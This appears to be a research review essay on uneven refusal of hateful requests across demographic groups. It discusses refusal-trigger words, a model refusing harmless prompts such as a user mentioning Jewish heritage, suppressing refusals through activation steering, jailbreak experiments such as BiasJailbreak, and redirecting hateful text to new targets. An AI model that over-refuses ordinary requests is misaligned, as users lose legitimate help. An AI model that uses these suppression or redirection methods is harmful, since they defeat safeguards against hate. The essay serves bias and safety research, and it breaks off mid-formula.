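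Other agencies have since taken different approaches. In August 2026 EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government. They argued that its neutrality standard was so poorly defined that an administration could use it to push developers towards its own political aims. The final clause mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgements, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual replies, but the government can still run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language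 of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

A day later the Pentagon issued guidance that kept both of the order's principles. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory, though military buyers can adapt the standard contract language to the risk of each purchase.

None of these documents sets a minimum level of protection against hateful requests. A test for demographic bias can't replace such a minimum, because a model that wrote hateful text about every group on request would show no difference between paired prompts. The General Services Administration's clause comes closest, since it requires vendors to report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. That would reveal a guardrail that got worse, but not one that was weak for every group from the start.

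## Why do guardrails react to the group named rather than to the harm?

The most likely reason is that models learn to refuse from examples in which some groups appear far more often than others, but nobody has shown this directly. Better evidence supports the narrower claim that changing a single word can make a model refuse a harmless request.

Khorramrouz and Levy measured selective refusal but did not study its causes. Outsiders can rarely study the causes in commercial models, because developers disclose little about their safety training data. Li, Chen and Saphra note in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) that it is often unclear whether a commercial guardrail is even part of the model or a separate program. Most experiments on causes therefore use small open-weight models, and few of these experiments compare target groups.

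There are four main explanations. Group names may act as triggers for refusal, the training data may cover groups unevenly, the reward model that scores replies during training may treat groups differently, and refusals may hide biases that training never removed. More than one could be true. For example, uneven data might turn a name into a trigger.

### Words that trigger refusals

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took 130 harmful prompts that eight open-weight models sometimes answered and added one alarming but unrelated word to the end of each. Refusal rates rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points.

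Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. A language model represents text as lists of numbers called activations. They recorded these just before the reply began, once with an alarming word at the end of the prompt and once with a neutral word of similar length, and averaged the difference over 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words. Adding this average difference to a model's activations made it refuse more often, and subtracting it made it refuse less often, so the difference helps cause refusals.

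The same measurement can rank other words by how far they push a model towards refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested 71,583 words on Qwen3.5-4B, and the highest-ranking ones included sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes. One version of the ranking had "antisemitic" in its top ten. When they added those ten words to harmless prompts that the model almost never refused, the refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words.

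In 98.6 per cent of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, which suggests it was not reacting to the word alone. If "antisemitic" is added to the end of a request for a packing list, the model may interpret it as a request for an antisemitic packing list, which is sensible to refuse.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues replaced the most alarming word in each prompt with a milder synonym. Two other language models checked the rewritten prompts and rejected many because the request had changed slightly. Among the prompts both accepted, refusals still fell by 5 to 20 points for harmless prompts, but only by 1 to 10 for harmful ones. Single words therefore seem to matter more for over-refusal than for correct refusals.

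Zhang and colleagues do not report where ordinary group names such as "Mexican" or "Muslim" fall in the ranking. They released their full word tables, so other researchers could look up these names.

In an example from Al Hasan and Biswas, a user told Llama-3-8B that Judaism was their heritage and identity, and the model declined to respond on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. The user's message contained no alarming words, so the refusal is hard to explain except as a reaction to the subject, though one example can't show how common this is.

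Identity swaps have already shown that changing the group named in a request can change whether a model refuses it. Saying that the name triggers refusals adds little to this finding unless the name has that effect whatever the request says about the group. The best evidence that it sometimes does is that models refuse some harmless prompts that name a group.

### When the user states an identity

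Several experiments on what triggers guardrails changed the requester's identity instead of the target group. Haq and Saldías compared stated identities with dialects by giving two models, Gemma and Qwen, 2,219 sentence openings under six conditions. In three conditions, the user was a male sales executive who stated his race or nationality. The other three included no biography. Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come only from Gemma.

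Gemma failed to complete a sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these failures were explicit refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. The table shows how the evasions were distributed across conditions, each of which had about 2,200 replies.

| Condition | Evasions | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 | 29% |
| User says he is White or Singaporean (two conditions) | 848 | 19% |
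| African American Vernacular English, no biography | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 4% |
| Singaporean English, no biography | 16 | 1% |

Changing "White" to "Black" raised the chance of a failure by an estimated 7.5 percentage points, while changing "White" to "Singaporean" lowered it by 1.8 points. Since only one word differs, this is good evidence that Gemma responds to the stated race.

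Including a biography made a bigger difference than which race it mentioned. African American Vernacular English drew slightly more evasions than standard English without a biography, although Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a way past the guardrail. Most of that dialect's apparent benefit came from leaving the biography out. Only Singaporean English drew clearly fewer evasions than standard English.

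It is also doubtful that safety training caused most of these failures, as Haq and Saldías suggest. A model that responds to half a sentence by requesting the rest may have misinterpreted the task. The explicit refusals don't follow the same pattern, because the user who said he was White received the most, 15 of the 38.

Li and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-3.5's refusals shifted with much subtler information about the user. They began each conversation with a short biography of the user, written by ChatGPT, and then made a request. The model refused requests for conservative political positions 76 per cent of the time when the user was liberal and 44 per cent when the user was conservative. For liberal positions, it refused liberal users 40 per cent of the time and conservative users 68 per cent.

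GPT-3.5's refusals also varied with the American football team a user supported. Li and colleagues compared refusals for each team's fans with those for openly conservative and openly liberal users. The more Republican a team's real fans were, the more closely the model's refusals matched those for conservatives, with a correlation of 0.42. A list of sensitive words couldn't produce this result, because a team's name isn't sensitive. The model seems to have inferred the user's politics and adjusted its refusals to match.

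The same study found that women, younger people and Asian Americans received more refusals when they asked for illegal or censored information. These differences are less certain because each group had only five biographies. Two sets of biographies for the same race also had significantly different refusal rates for these requests, so details of the biographies may explain some of the differences between groups.

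Lee and Seong (2024), in *BiasJailbreak*, found that a stated requester identity also changed how often models complied with unrelated harmful requests.

These experiments show that refusals depend on more than the content of a request. The jokes showed this too, since models refused or wrote them depending on the speaker. But the experiments don't explain why a model protects one target group better than another.

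### Uneven training data

Brito and colleagues suggest that safety training concentrates on the groups most prominent in US public debate. This would explain why the models they tested protected Black people much better than disabled people, and why the gap was smaller in Portuguese. But Brito and colleagues did not examine or vary any training data, so this remains a conjecture.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested how uneven data could have such an effect, though not with demographic groups. They took harmful requests from a safety training set and had GPT-4o remove the harm while keeping everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help retrieving them legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 that had no safeguards and trained it to refuse the original harmful requests.

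The model refused 3.6 per cent of the harmless versions before this training and all of them afterwards. It still refused 71 per cent when ordinary harmless requests carried most of the weight in training. The refusal rate fell to 45 per cent when Xue and colleagues reworded the harmless versions to resemble the originals less. The model had learned to refuse requests that mentioned filing cabinets and offices, as well as requests to steal from them.

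The choice of harmless examples made a large difference. With about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the model refused 96 per cent of school maths problems. With 248 examples that closely resembled the harmful requests, it refused 1 per cent. This suggests that a model must be trained on harmful and harmless requests that share features to learn which features matter.

A group's name could trigger refusals in the same way. Suppose a training set pairs thousands of hateful requests about Jews with refusals but includes few harmless requests about them. The model may learn to refuse any request that mentions Jews. If the set hardly mentions Taoists, the model can rely only on how hostile a request about them is, and it may miss mild hostility.

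If this is right, models should refuse harmless requests most often when those requests mention the groups they protect best. The figures fit only loosely. GPT-5.2 refused more harmless English prompts about a "Black person" than about a "Jewish person", and Brito and colleagues found that Black people were better protected than Jews. But GPT-5.2 also refused more prompts about an "Asian person" than about a "Jewish person", although Chinese people were poorly protected in the attack tests. The refusal and attack results also come from different models.

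A direct test would be to train copies of the same model on data that differ only in how often each group appears, then compare the copies' refusals.

### The reward model

Many developers use people's choices between pairs of replies to train a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring replies. If raters had to choose between a refusal and a reply that complies, the standard method would relate their choices to the scores as follows:

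share of raters who prefer the refusal = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of refusal − score of compliance))

Suppose 90 per cent of raters prefer a refusal to a list of stereotypes about Mexicans, but only 60 per cent prefer a refusal when the same list is about French people. Refusing then scores about 2.2 points higher than complying for Mexicans, but only 0.4 points higher for the French. Training therefore pushes the language model much more strongly to refuse the first request, although nobody wrote a rule that treats the two nationalities differently.

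These numbers are invented, and the closest published evidence concerns a different kind of group. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight reward models on the abstracts of 2,000 scientific papers from each of eight fields, treating fields such as physics and economics as occupational groups. Each reward model scored the real abstract as a reply to a prompt that gave the paper's title and asked for an abstract.

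All eight reward models gave some fields significantly higher average scores than others, with differences in at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields for each model. Song and colleagues call this unfair because experts wrote all the abstracts, which should therefore be equally good. But abstracts in different fields also differ in length and style, and the scores may reflect those differences. The results show that reward models can favour some kinds of text over others, but not that they favour refusals for some target groups.

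A study of dialect is slightly more relevant, though it concerns how a text is written rather than whom it attacks. Mire and colleagues (2025), whose work Haq and Saldías summarise, found that reward models tend to score texts in African American Language lower, and that their accuracy on these texts was about 4 per cent lower.

To test whether a reward model favors refusal more for some groups than for others, researchers could give it the same hateful request about different groups, each with the same refusal and the same compliant reply, and compare how much higher it scores the refusal for each group. This should be easy with open-weight reward models, but no one appears to have published such a test.

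### Biases behind the refusals

A model may refuse to express a prejudice that it still has. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by suppressing refusals in ten open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each of the 4,800 questions asked the model to pick which of ten groups was most likely to fit a description. The descriptions were flattering (such as a strong job candidate), insulting (a healthcare scammer) or neutral (a person who drinks water).

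To suppress refusals, the researchers compared activations for harmful and harmless prompts unrelated to demographic groups, then removed the difference while the model answered. Five of the models normally gave a usable answer to 13 to 49 per cent of the questions, but answered 94 to 100 per cent with refusals suppressed.

Many of the answers were stereotypes. If a model chose evenly, each group would receive 10 per cent of its choices. Llama 3.1 8B chose "Black" about 56 per cent of the time as the race of the prisoner most likely to reoffend, and "American" about 91 per cent of the time as the nationality of a strong job candidate.

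The size of these preferences is hard to interpret because the questions offered no neutral option. A model with only a slight preference for one group may still choose it nearly every time. Himelstein and colleagues also checked whether suppressing refusals creates bias by comparing Llama's scores on an existing bias test with and without suppression. The scores barely changed, but the refusal rate also fell only slightly, from 73 to 69 per cent. When they removed the option to decline, the refusal rate fell to 37 per cent and stronger biases appeared. The check is therefore reassuring only about cases where suppression barely reduced refusals.

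Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?*, avoided the problem by not measuring refusals. They took 1,000 hostile sentences, removed the name of the group and measured how much the remaining words raised the probability that each model assigned to each possible name. This method doesn't require the model to write anything hateful.

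In four of the five open-weight models that Dutta and colleagues tested, Jews were among the three groups most strongly linked to the hostile sentences. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 also strongly linked Muslims to these sentences. The links to both groups were much stronger in Gemma 2 than in its predecessor, so newer models weren't always less biased. Llama 3 was the least biased overall.

A strong link doesn't necessarily mean that the model would express the prejudice. A model trained on a lot of text about antisemitism will have learned what antisemites say, and this method can't easily distinguish such knowledge from bias.

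Hidden bias can explain why hateful text comes out when a refusal fails, but it doesn't by itself explain why refusals are uneven. Jews and Muslims, for example, had some of the strongest links to hostile sentences in this audit, yet they were the religious groups that Khorramrouz and Levy's models protected best. Developers may have worked hardest on prejudices they knew were common. Models may also recognise familiar prejudices more easily. Neither study compared its bias scores with refusal rates for hateful requests about the same groups, so neither can test these explanations.

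### Recognising harm and refusing it

Selective refusal could arise at two points inside a model. The model might rate hostile text about Taoists as less harmful than the same text about Jews, or it might rate the two as equally harmful but refuse only one.

Recognizing that a request is harmful and refusing it are separate steps, according to Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found one pattern of activations that tracks whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model will refuse it. To tell the two apart, they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern changed the answer from no to yes, while strengthening the refusal pattern usually left it at no, even though doing so made models refuse ordinary requests. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the two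 patterns more closely.

Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages, shows a similar pattern across languages, refusing harmful requests less reliably in some than in others. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found that the model's internal signal for harm was nearly the same in all six languages tested, though stronger in English. When they boosted this signal at every step of the reply, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously fulfilled, but only 4 per cent of harmless ones. This suggests that the model had mostly detected the harm but not refused.

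The same could be true of groups, but no one appears to have tested it. Researchers would need to send an open-weight model the same hateful request about different groups and compare the harm and refusal signals. If the harm signal were equally strong for Jews and Taoists but the refusal signal were not, the problem would lie in how the model learned to refuse. If the harm signal were weaker for Taoists, that could be an error, or it could correctly reflect that the same words do less damage to some groups. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal varies more between types of risk than the refusal signal does, so it is plausible that the harm signal also varies between groups.

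The existing evidence rules out the simplest explanations. Guardrails have refused users for mentioning a Jewish heritage, so they can't be reacting only to harm. They also treat football fans differently according to their team's politics, which matching words against a list would not explain.

Uneven training data and an uneven reward model could leave a finished model with the same habits, so telling them apart requires access to the model during training. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating their word measurements at successive stages of safety training to see when the model becomes sensitive to group names. The likelier cause would be the data if this happened while the model was learning from example refusals, or the reward model's scores if it happened only once the reward model was in use.

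## Can training or written rules make refusals even?

In an experiment on one small Llama model, extra training strengthened protection for a group that the training examples left out, but the experiment doesn't show whether refusals became more even. The evidence for written rules is weaker. A fairness instruction in the prompt narrowed the gaps between groups in three models but reduced harmful output in only one. OpenAI publishes scores for how well its models follow its rules, but they aren't broken down by demographic group.

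### How preference training works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a hateful request, the preferred reply would be a refusal and the rejected one the hateful text.

DPO does without the separate reward model described in the previous section. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the original model for comparison and trains another copy as follows:

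1. Take a prompt and its two replies, and calculate how probable each reply is under both copies.
2. Work out how much training has raised or lowered the probability of each reply so far.
3. Subtract the change for the rejected reply from the change for the preferred one. The result is the margin.
4. Adjust the model slightly to increase the margin, and go on to the next pair.

In symbols, with P_new for the copy in training and P_old for the unchanged one:

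margin = ln(P_new(preferred) ÷ P_old(preferred)) − ln(P_new(rejected) ÷ P_old(rejected))

loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × margin)))

Training lowers the loss. The developer chooses β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the original. Before training, the two copies are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the refusal four times as probable as before and the hateful reply half as probable. The margin rises to ln 4 − ln 0.5, or about 2.1, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.59.

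The formula doesn't refer to demographic groups. Training averages the loss over all the pairs, so the more pairs a group appears in, the more influence it has.

### Training on attacks against other groups

Brito and colleagues applied DPO to the 1-billion-parameter Llama model from their attack tests. The rejected replies were harmful texts that this model had written. The preferred replies were refusals of the same prompts by Gemini, the most resistant model they had tested. They used low-rank adaptation, which takes less compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

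One run left every prompt about Native Americans out of the training data, then tested the model on about 2,000 of those prompts. Another left out one of the four types of attack, the one the model resisted least well.

| Left out of training | Defence rate before | Defence rate after | Share of harmful replies eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Americans | 32% | 73% | 60% |
| One type of attack | 6% | 39% | 35% |

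With 2,000 prompts, chance would shift the difference by only about 3 points, so it can't explain the improvement for Native Americans. This is good evidence that protection can transfer to a group left out of the new training. Such transfer is useful because no developer can write examples about every group that someone might want to attack.

It is less clear what the model learned. Brito and colleagues think it learned a general concept of harm. But the prompts about Native Americans had the same machine author, story settings and types of attack as the training prompts, so the model may partly have learned to refuse anything that looked like one of these attacks. That probably isn't the full explanation, because in the other run the model also got better at resisting a type of attack it hadn't seen. Still, a smaller share of the harmful replies disappeared in that run, which suggests that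 familiarity with the attacks explains part of the improvement on the prompts about Native Americans.

Harmless prompts in the same elaborate style would help to separate the two explanations, but the experiment had none. A model that refused every complicated request would have scored 100 per cent. This is a concern because the version of Llama 3 that Xue and colleagues trained to refuse harmful requests also refused all the harmless lookalikes. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that they can't assess over-refusal and that the effect on the model's general abilities is an open question.

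### Did the gap between groups narrow?

Brito and colleagues present the experiment as a way to reduce selective refusal, but they don't report whether training changed the model's original spread of 5.9 percentage points across groups. They also don't give defence rates for the groups that stayed in the training data.

Those missing rates could change the conclusion. The model's defence rate for Native Americans started at 32 per cent, 4 points below its overall rate of 36 per cent, and rose to 73 per cent. The gap would have shrunk to 2 points if the overall rate rose to 75 per cent, but tripled to 12 if it rose to 85 per cent, even though both rates would have more than doubled.

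Leaving out Native Americans was also a fairly easy test, because models protected them only slightly less well than average. Leaving out people with mental disabilities would have been harder. Brito and colleagues don't say whether the training data still included the Portuguese prompts about the native peoples of Brazil. If it did, the model had seen attacks on a closely related group.

The preferred replies could introduce Gemini's own bias. A pair exists only if Llama wrote harmful text and Gemini refused the same prompt. Suppose Llama fails on 1,400 prompts about each of two groups, and Gemini refuses 70 per cent of those about one group and 40 per cent of those about the other. The training set then has 980 pairs about the first group and 560 about the second, so training covers the second group less because Gemini refused fewer prompts about it. A developer could avoid this by using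 the same number of pairs for each group, but Brito and colleagues don't report how many they had for each.

The choice of model also limits the result, because this Llama model's refusals were already fairly even across groups for a model with its defence rate. An experiment on Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B would show whether preference training helps where the gaps between groups are widest.

### Training on identity swaps

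A more direct approach would be to train on the same request with different groups in it. For example, developers could fill the blank in a template request for a hostile essay with "Jews", "Taoists" and "atheists". For each version, the preferred reply would be a refusal and the rejected reply would be the essay. Every group would then appear equally often and in otherwise identical requests, so the group's name would not predict whether the model should refuse.

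Xue and colleagues' results suggest that the training set would also need harmless templates with the same names, such as a request for a short history of Taoism, with a helpful answer as the preferred reply.

A developer could also penalise uneven decisions explicitly, by adding a term to the loss:

penalty = λ × (R_A − R_B)²

R_A and R_B are the model's probabilities of refusing the same request about groups A and B, and λ sets how heavily uneven refusals are penalised. With λ at 1, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.25. The penalty is zero if both are 0.9, but also if both are 0.1, when the model rarely protects either group. The penalty is therefore safe only alongside training that favours refusing hateful requests.

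Swapping has an advantage over equalising average refusal rates because it evens out decisions about individual requests. But it works only for requests that make sense about every group in the set, so it can't be used for many of the disguised attacks in MiJaBench.

Even if a model answered direct requests with perfect consistency, the indirect attack might still work. To prevent it, the training set would need pairs in which the prompt asks to change the target and the preferred reply declines. Brito and colleagues didn't test requests of this kind.

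### A fairness instruction in the prompt

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes far fewer resources than training. In *BiasJailbreak*, Lee and Seong (2024) tested one called BiasDefense, which places text before and after the user's request to encourage fairness and equity.

The experiment varied the identity of the requester rather than the group targeted. In each prompt, the user claimed an identity, such as Black or White, and asked for something forbidden, such as help with an illegal activity. Without the defence, models complied more often when the user claimed a marginalised identity.

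The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded before and after Lee and Seong added BiasDefense. The last column is recalculated from their figures and gives both kinds of user equal weight.

| Model | Marginalised identity | Privileged identity | Gap (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 28.11 → 17.14 | 19.33 → 14.29 | 8.78 → 2.85 | 23.72 → 15.72 |
| Phi | 43.86 → 42.08 | 38.29 → 40.75 | 5.57 → 1.33 | 41.08 → 41.42 |
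| Qwen2 | 19.71 → 17.50 | 16.71 → 19.00 | 3.00 → −1.50 | 18.21 → 18.25 |

The gap shrank in all three models, but only Llama 2 became safer. In Phi and Qwen2, success rates fell for marginalised identities and rose by about as much for privileged ones, so the average barely changed. In Qwen2, the rate ended up higher for privileged identities than for marginalised ones.

Lee and Seong describe the results more favourably. They write that both rates fell in Llama 2 and Qwen2, but their table contradicts this. They also write that the overall average fell, which is true only when the three models are pooled. The pooled average fell from 27.7 to 25.1 per cent, and the whole improvement comes from Llama 2.

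The rates before and after may not be comparable. The baseline figures match a benchmark of 100 harmful prompts, which Lee and Seong repeated for each identity. Llama 2's original 28.11 per cent fits 253 successes in 900 attempts, or nine identities. Its later 17.14 per cent fits 120 in 700, or seven identities. It can't come from 900 attempts, since 154 successes would give 17.11 and 155 would give 17.22. The figures for Phi and Qwen2 have the same problem. Lee and Seong seem to have used different sets of identities before and after, which may explain some of the change in the gaps. Qwen2's original 3-point gap was also small enough to be chance.

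Lee and Seong tested the two parts of the instruction separately on Llama 2. The text before the request lowered the average success rate to 21.2 per cent but left the gap almost unchanged, at 8.7 points. The text after the request reversed the gap, to 3.7 points, and raised the average to 25.5 per cent. Only the full instruction both lowered the average and narrowed the gap.

An instruction that doesn't mention fairness can have much of the same effect. Lee and Seong also tried an existing defence that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness. It lowered Llama 2's average to 17.7 per cent, which was three-quarters of the improvement from BiasDefense, but left a wider gap of 5.7 points. Another existing defence, a reminder to behave responsibly, raised the average to 30.5 per cent. Since a sensible-sounding instruction can make results worse, developers need to test each one on the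 model that will use it.

BiasDefense added only 2.4 per cent to the running time of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and slightly lowered GPT-4o's score on a sample of exam questions, from 88.3 to 86.9 per cent. But Lee and Seong didn't report whether it made GPT-4o more resistant, although GPT-4o had the widest gap in their main comparison, at 12.8 points.

### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's written rule is even-handed. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version of the company's rules told models to "avoid hateful content directed at protected groups". The examples about Christians and White people showed that "protected groups" includes more than minorities.

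OpenAI also says that the public document is fully consistent with the intended model behaviour but may leave out details. Outsiders therefore can't check whether more detailed guidance treats some groups differently.

OpenAI has since reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so a major change to the rule on hateful content seems unlikely, though its wording may differ.

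Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about hard cases. If examples about hateful content have the same flaw, they may do little to make refusals even, because models seem to be most uneven on jokes, stereotypes and one-sided essays. A model can learn from an extreme example that putting Christians in camps is unacceptable without learning how to handle a mildly contemptuous joke.

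In 2024, Anthropic addressed majority groups more directly in its system prompt for Claude 3 Opus, the standing instructions the model received at the start of each conversation. Anthropic told Claude not to engage in stereotyping, including negative stereotyping of majority groups. The wording suggests that Anthropic didn't expect a plain ban on stereotyping to cover majorities reliably. Khorramrouz and Levy later measured this gap in other companies' models.

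The instruction applied to Anthropic's own apps. Outside developers who use Claude through its programming interface supply their own instructions, and researchers who send thousands of requests usually use that interface too. So the gaps that Kim and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku's jokes probably don't show whether such an instruction works.

*Claude's Constitution*, a long document that Anthropic uses in training, now describes how the company wants its general-access models to behave. Anthropic calls it the final authority on Claude's intended character and aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. Using a document in training can shape a model's behaviour in any conversation, while a system prompt affects only the conversations that include it. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to the document.

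### Do the rules change what models do?

OpenAI's models have become better at following its rules, but the published scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering every part of the *Model Spec* that concerns text, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

| Model | Replies that followed the rules |
|---|---|
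| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading. It scored each reply from 1 to 7 based on the rules, the conversation and a short description of what compliance would mean, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliance. Judge models can favour their own replies, which may have helped GPT-5 Thinking get the top score. Its 2-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is also small enough to be chance.

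Older models were at a disadvantage because OpenAI had changed the rules after training them. Guo and Wolfe expected some improvement in newer models for that reason, but they think much of the improvement is real. But newer models also differ from GPT-4o in many other ways, so a fair test of the rules would need two versions of the same model, one trained with a rule and one without.

The scores are even weaker evidence about selective refusal. The 596 conversations cover 225 points, an average of fewer than three each, so at most a handful concern hateful content. They also reflect everyday use, with no attempts to trick the model. A model could follow the rule on hateful content in all of them and still refuse hateful requests about Mexicans far more often than those about Americans. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' written rules, also found significant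 gaps between the rules and the models' behavior.

There is better evidence that instructions in a prompt can change behaviour. BiasDefense changed Llama 2's behaviour this way, and Chu and colleagues greatly reduced harmful replies by telling models to check whether the material they were editing was safe. Researchers could easily test Anthropic's 2024 instruction by sending identity-swapped requests to one model with and without the sentence about majority groups, then comparing both the gap in refusals between groups and the amount of hateful text. The results for Phi and Qwen2 show why both measures are needed.

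### Judging the content and intent

Khorramrouz and Levy's proposal to judge requests by content and intent is the right aim in most cases, but the two raise different problems.

A model can judge a user's intent only from what the user reveals, and a user who wants hateful text has good reason to invent an innocent purpose. Under OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour, a model should refuse to help a user who states an illicit intent, even if it would give someone else the same information. When the intent is unclear, the model should assume the best and usually comply, provided no other rule forbids it, and it shouldn't question users about their motives in order to decide. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but it means that checking stated intent mostly catches careless people. A guardrail against hateful text therefore has to rely largely on the content of the finished text.

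Judging the content of a request is more promising, and the simplest way to do that is to hide the group's name. A model that assesses the request with the name blanked out must reach the same decision for every group. For example, a request to argue that a group is unfit for important jobs is contemptuous whichever group it names.

This method can fail because the group's name sometimes determines whether a request is harmful. A joke about loving money may be harmless when it is about bankers, but it repeats an old antisemitic stereotype when it is about Jews. With the name hidden, a guardrail would have to refuse both jokes or allow both.

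A developer could avoid this problem by having the model check each request twice, once with the group's name hidden and once with it visible, and refuse if either version is hateful. The first check would give every group the same minimum protection, and the second would add protection where a group's history makes a text worse. Refusals would still be uneven, but only above that minimum and for reasons the developer could explain. To stop redirection as well, the model would have to run both checks on the text an edit would produce.

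## Would a separate filter on the text close the gap?

A separate filter would probably stop much of the hateful text that users redirect at well-protected groups, but it wouldn't close the gap between groups. Filters, like models, miss hatred of some groups more often than hatred of others.

An output filter is still a natural defense against the indirect attack because it classifies the finished text, however the user obtained it. It would classify an article attacking Jews the same way whether the model wrote it from scratch or adapted it from an article about Taoists.

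The only test of selective refusal with a filter switched on is discouraging. When Khorramrouz and Levy set Gemini 1.5 Pro's filter to block only high-probability harm, the mix of replies did not change significantly, and the nationalities with the most refusals stayed the same. That setting is the most lenient one that blocks anything, and they did not try the stricter ones. Gemini also refused most of the requests by itself, which left mostly milder texts for the filter to catch. They also did not try the indirect attack on Gemini, so the result doesn't show how the filter would handle redirected text.

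### The same statement about seven groups

The clearest evidence on whether classifiers treat groups equally comes from changing only the group named in a sentence. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) does this with HateCheck, a collection of short statements for testing hate speech detectors. HateCheck has 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 not, that appear in identical form for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

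In September 2026 Wang and Song had four language models label every version. All four are general-purpose models from Chinese developers, so the results may not hold for Western models or for purpose-built guard models. For each group, they calculated how much more often a model missed hateful statements than it did for the other six groups:

excess miss rate = miss rate for the group − average miss rate for the other six groups on the same templates

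| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess miss rate for women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 |

Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful statements when they were about women and 15 when they were about immigrants. The published rates imply only three or four misses for the other five groups combined. MiniMax's small excess could be due to chance.

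The accuracy scores do not reveal this gap. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of hateful statements that a model labels correctly and the share of harmless ones. Women are the target of only a seventh of the hateful statements, so removing Hy4's excess of 8.3 points would raise the first rate by about 1.2 points and balanced accuracy by about 0.6. MiniMax has the lowest accuracy of the four models but the smallest gap. A developer who chose a filter by accuracy would have picked DeepSeek, which has the second-largest gap.

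Wang and Song also asked each model for a brief reason. In 22 of its 30 misses, Hy4 either denied that the statement targeted women as a group or treated it as personal, but described the same words about another group as an attack on a protected group. For instance, it called a statement of disdain for some women a strong personal dislike, but called the same statement about trans people hate speech. The contrast is consistent, though a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its decision.

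Some of these decisions are defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the identity, so the same threat may suggest a private quarrel in one case and prejudice in the other. This can't explain all the misses, because some of the statements were insults to women in general.

Giving the models a definition of hate speech did not solve the problem. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, and DeepSeek's fell from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't list immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, with its outputs sometimes citing the omission as the reason. Adding a written definition can therefore weaken protection for groups it omits, even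 when it doesn't strengthen protection for those it lists.

False alarms were much more even across groups when the groups were compared on identical templates. Across all the harmless statements, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of those about Black people, but no more than 3.6 per cent for any other group. Most of the difference came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves and which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On identical templates, GLM's false alarm rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for Black people, and the lower end of the margin of error was just above zero.

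One of the models' shared mistakes could be useful against redirection. All four mislabelled the same 26 HateCheck statements. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or attacks on targets that aren't protected groups, which the models flagged as hateful but HateCheck does not. A filter that makes the same mistake might block a hostile text about estate agents before a user could redirect it at a religion, though it would also block some villains' dialogue.

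### A threshold that depends on the target

Identity swaps work only with generic statements. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared groups without swapping names. It used Rasch measurement, a statistical method long applied to exams to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here, the method separates how hateful a comment is from how readily a rater calls things hateful.

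Each rater answered ten questions about a comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence, mostly on five-point scales. For two neighbouring answers on a scale, the model is:

ln(odds of the more hateful answer) = H − D − S − T − B

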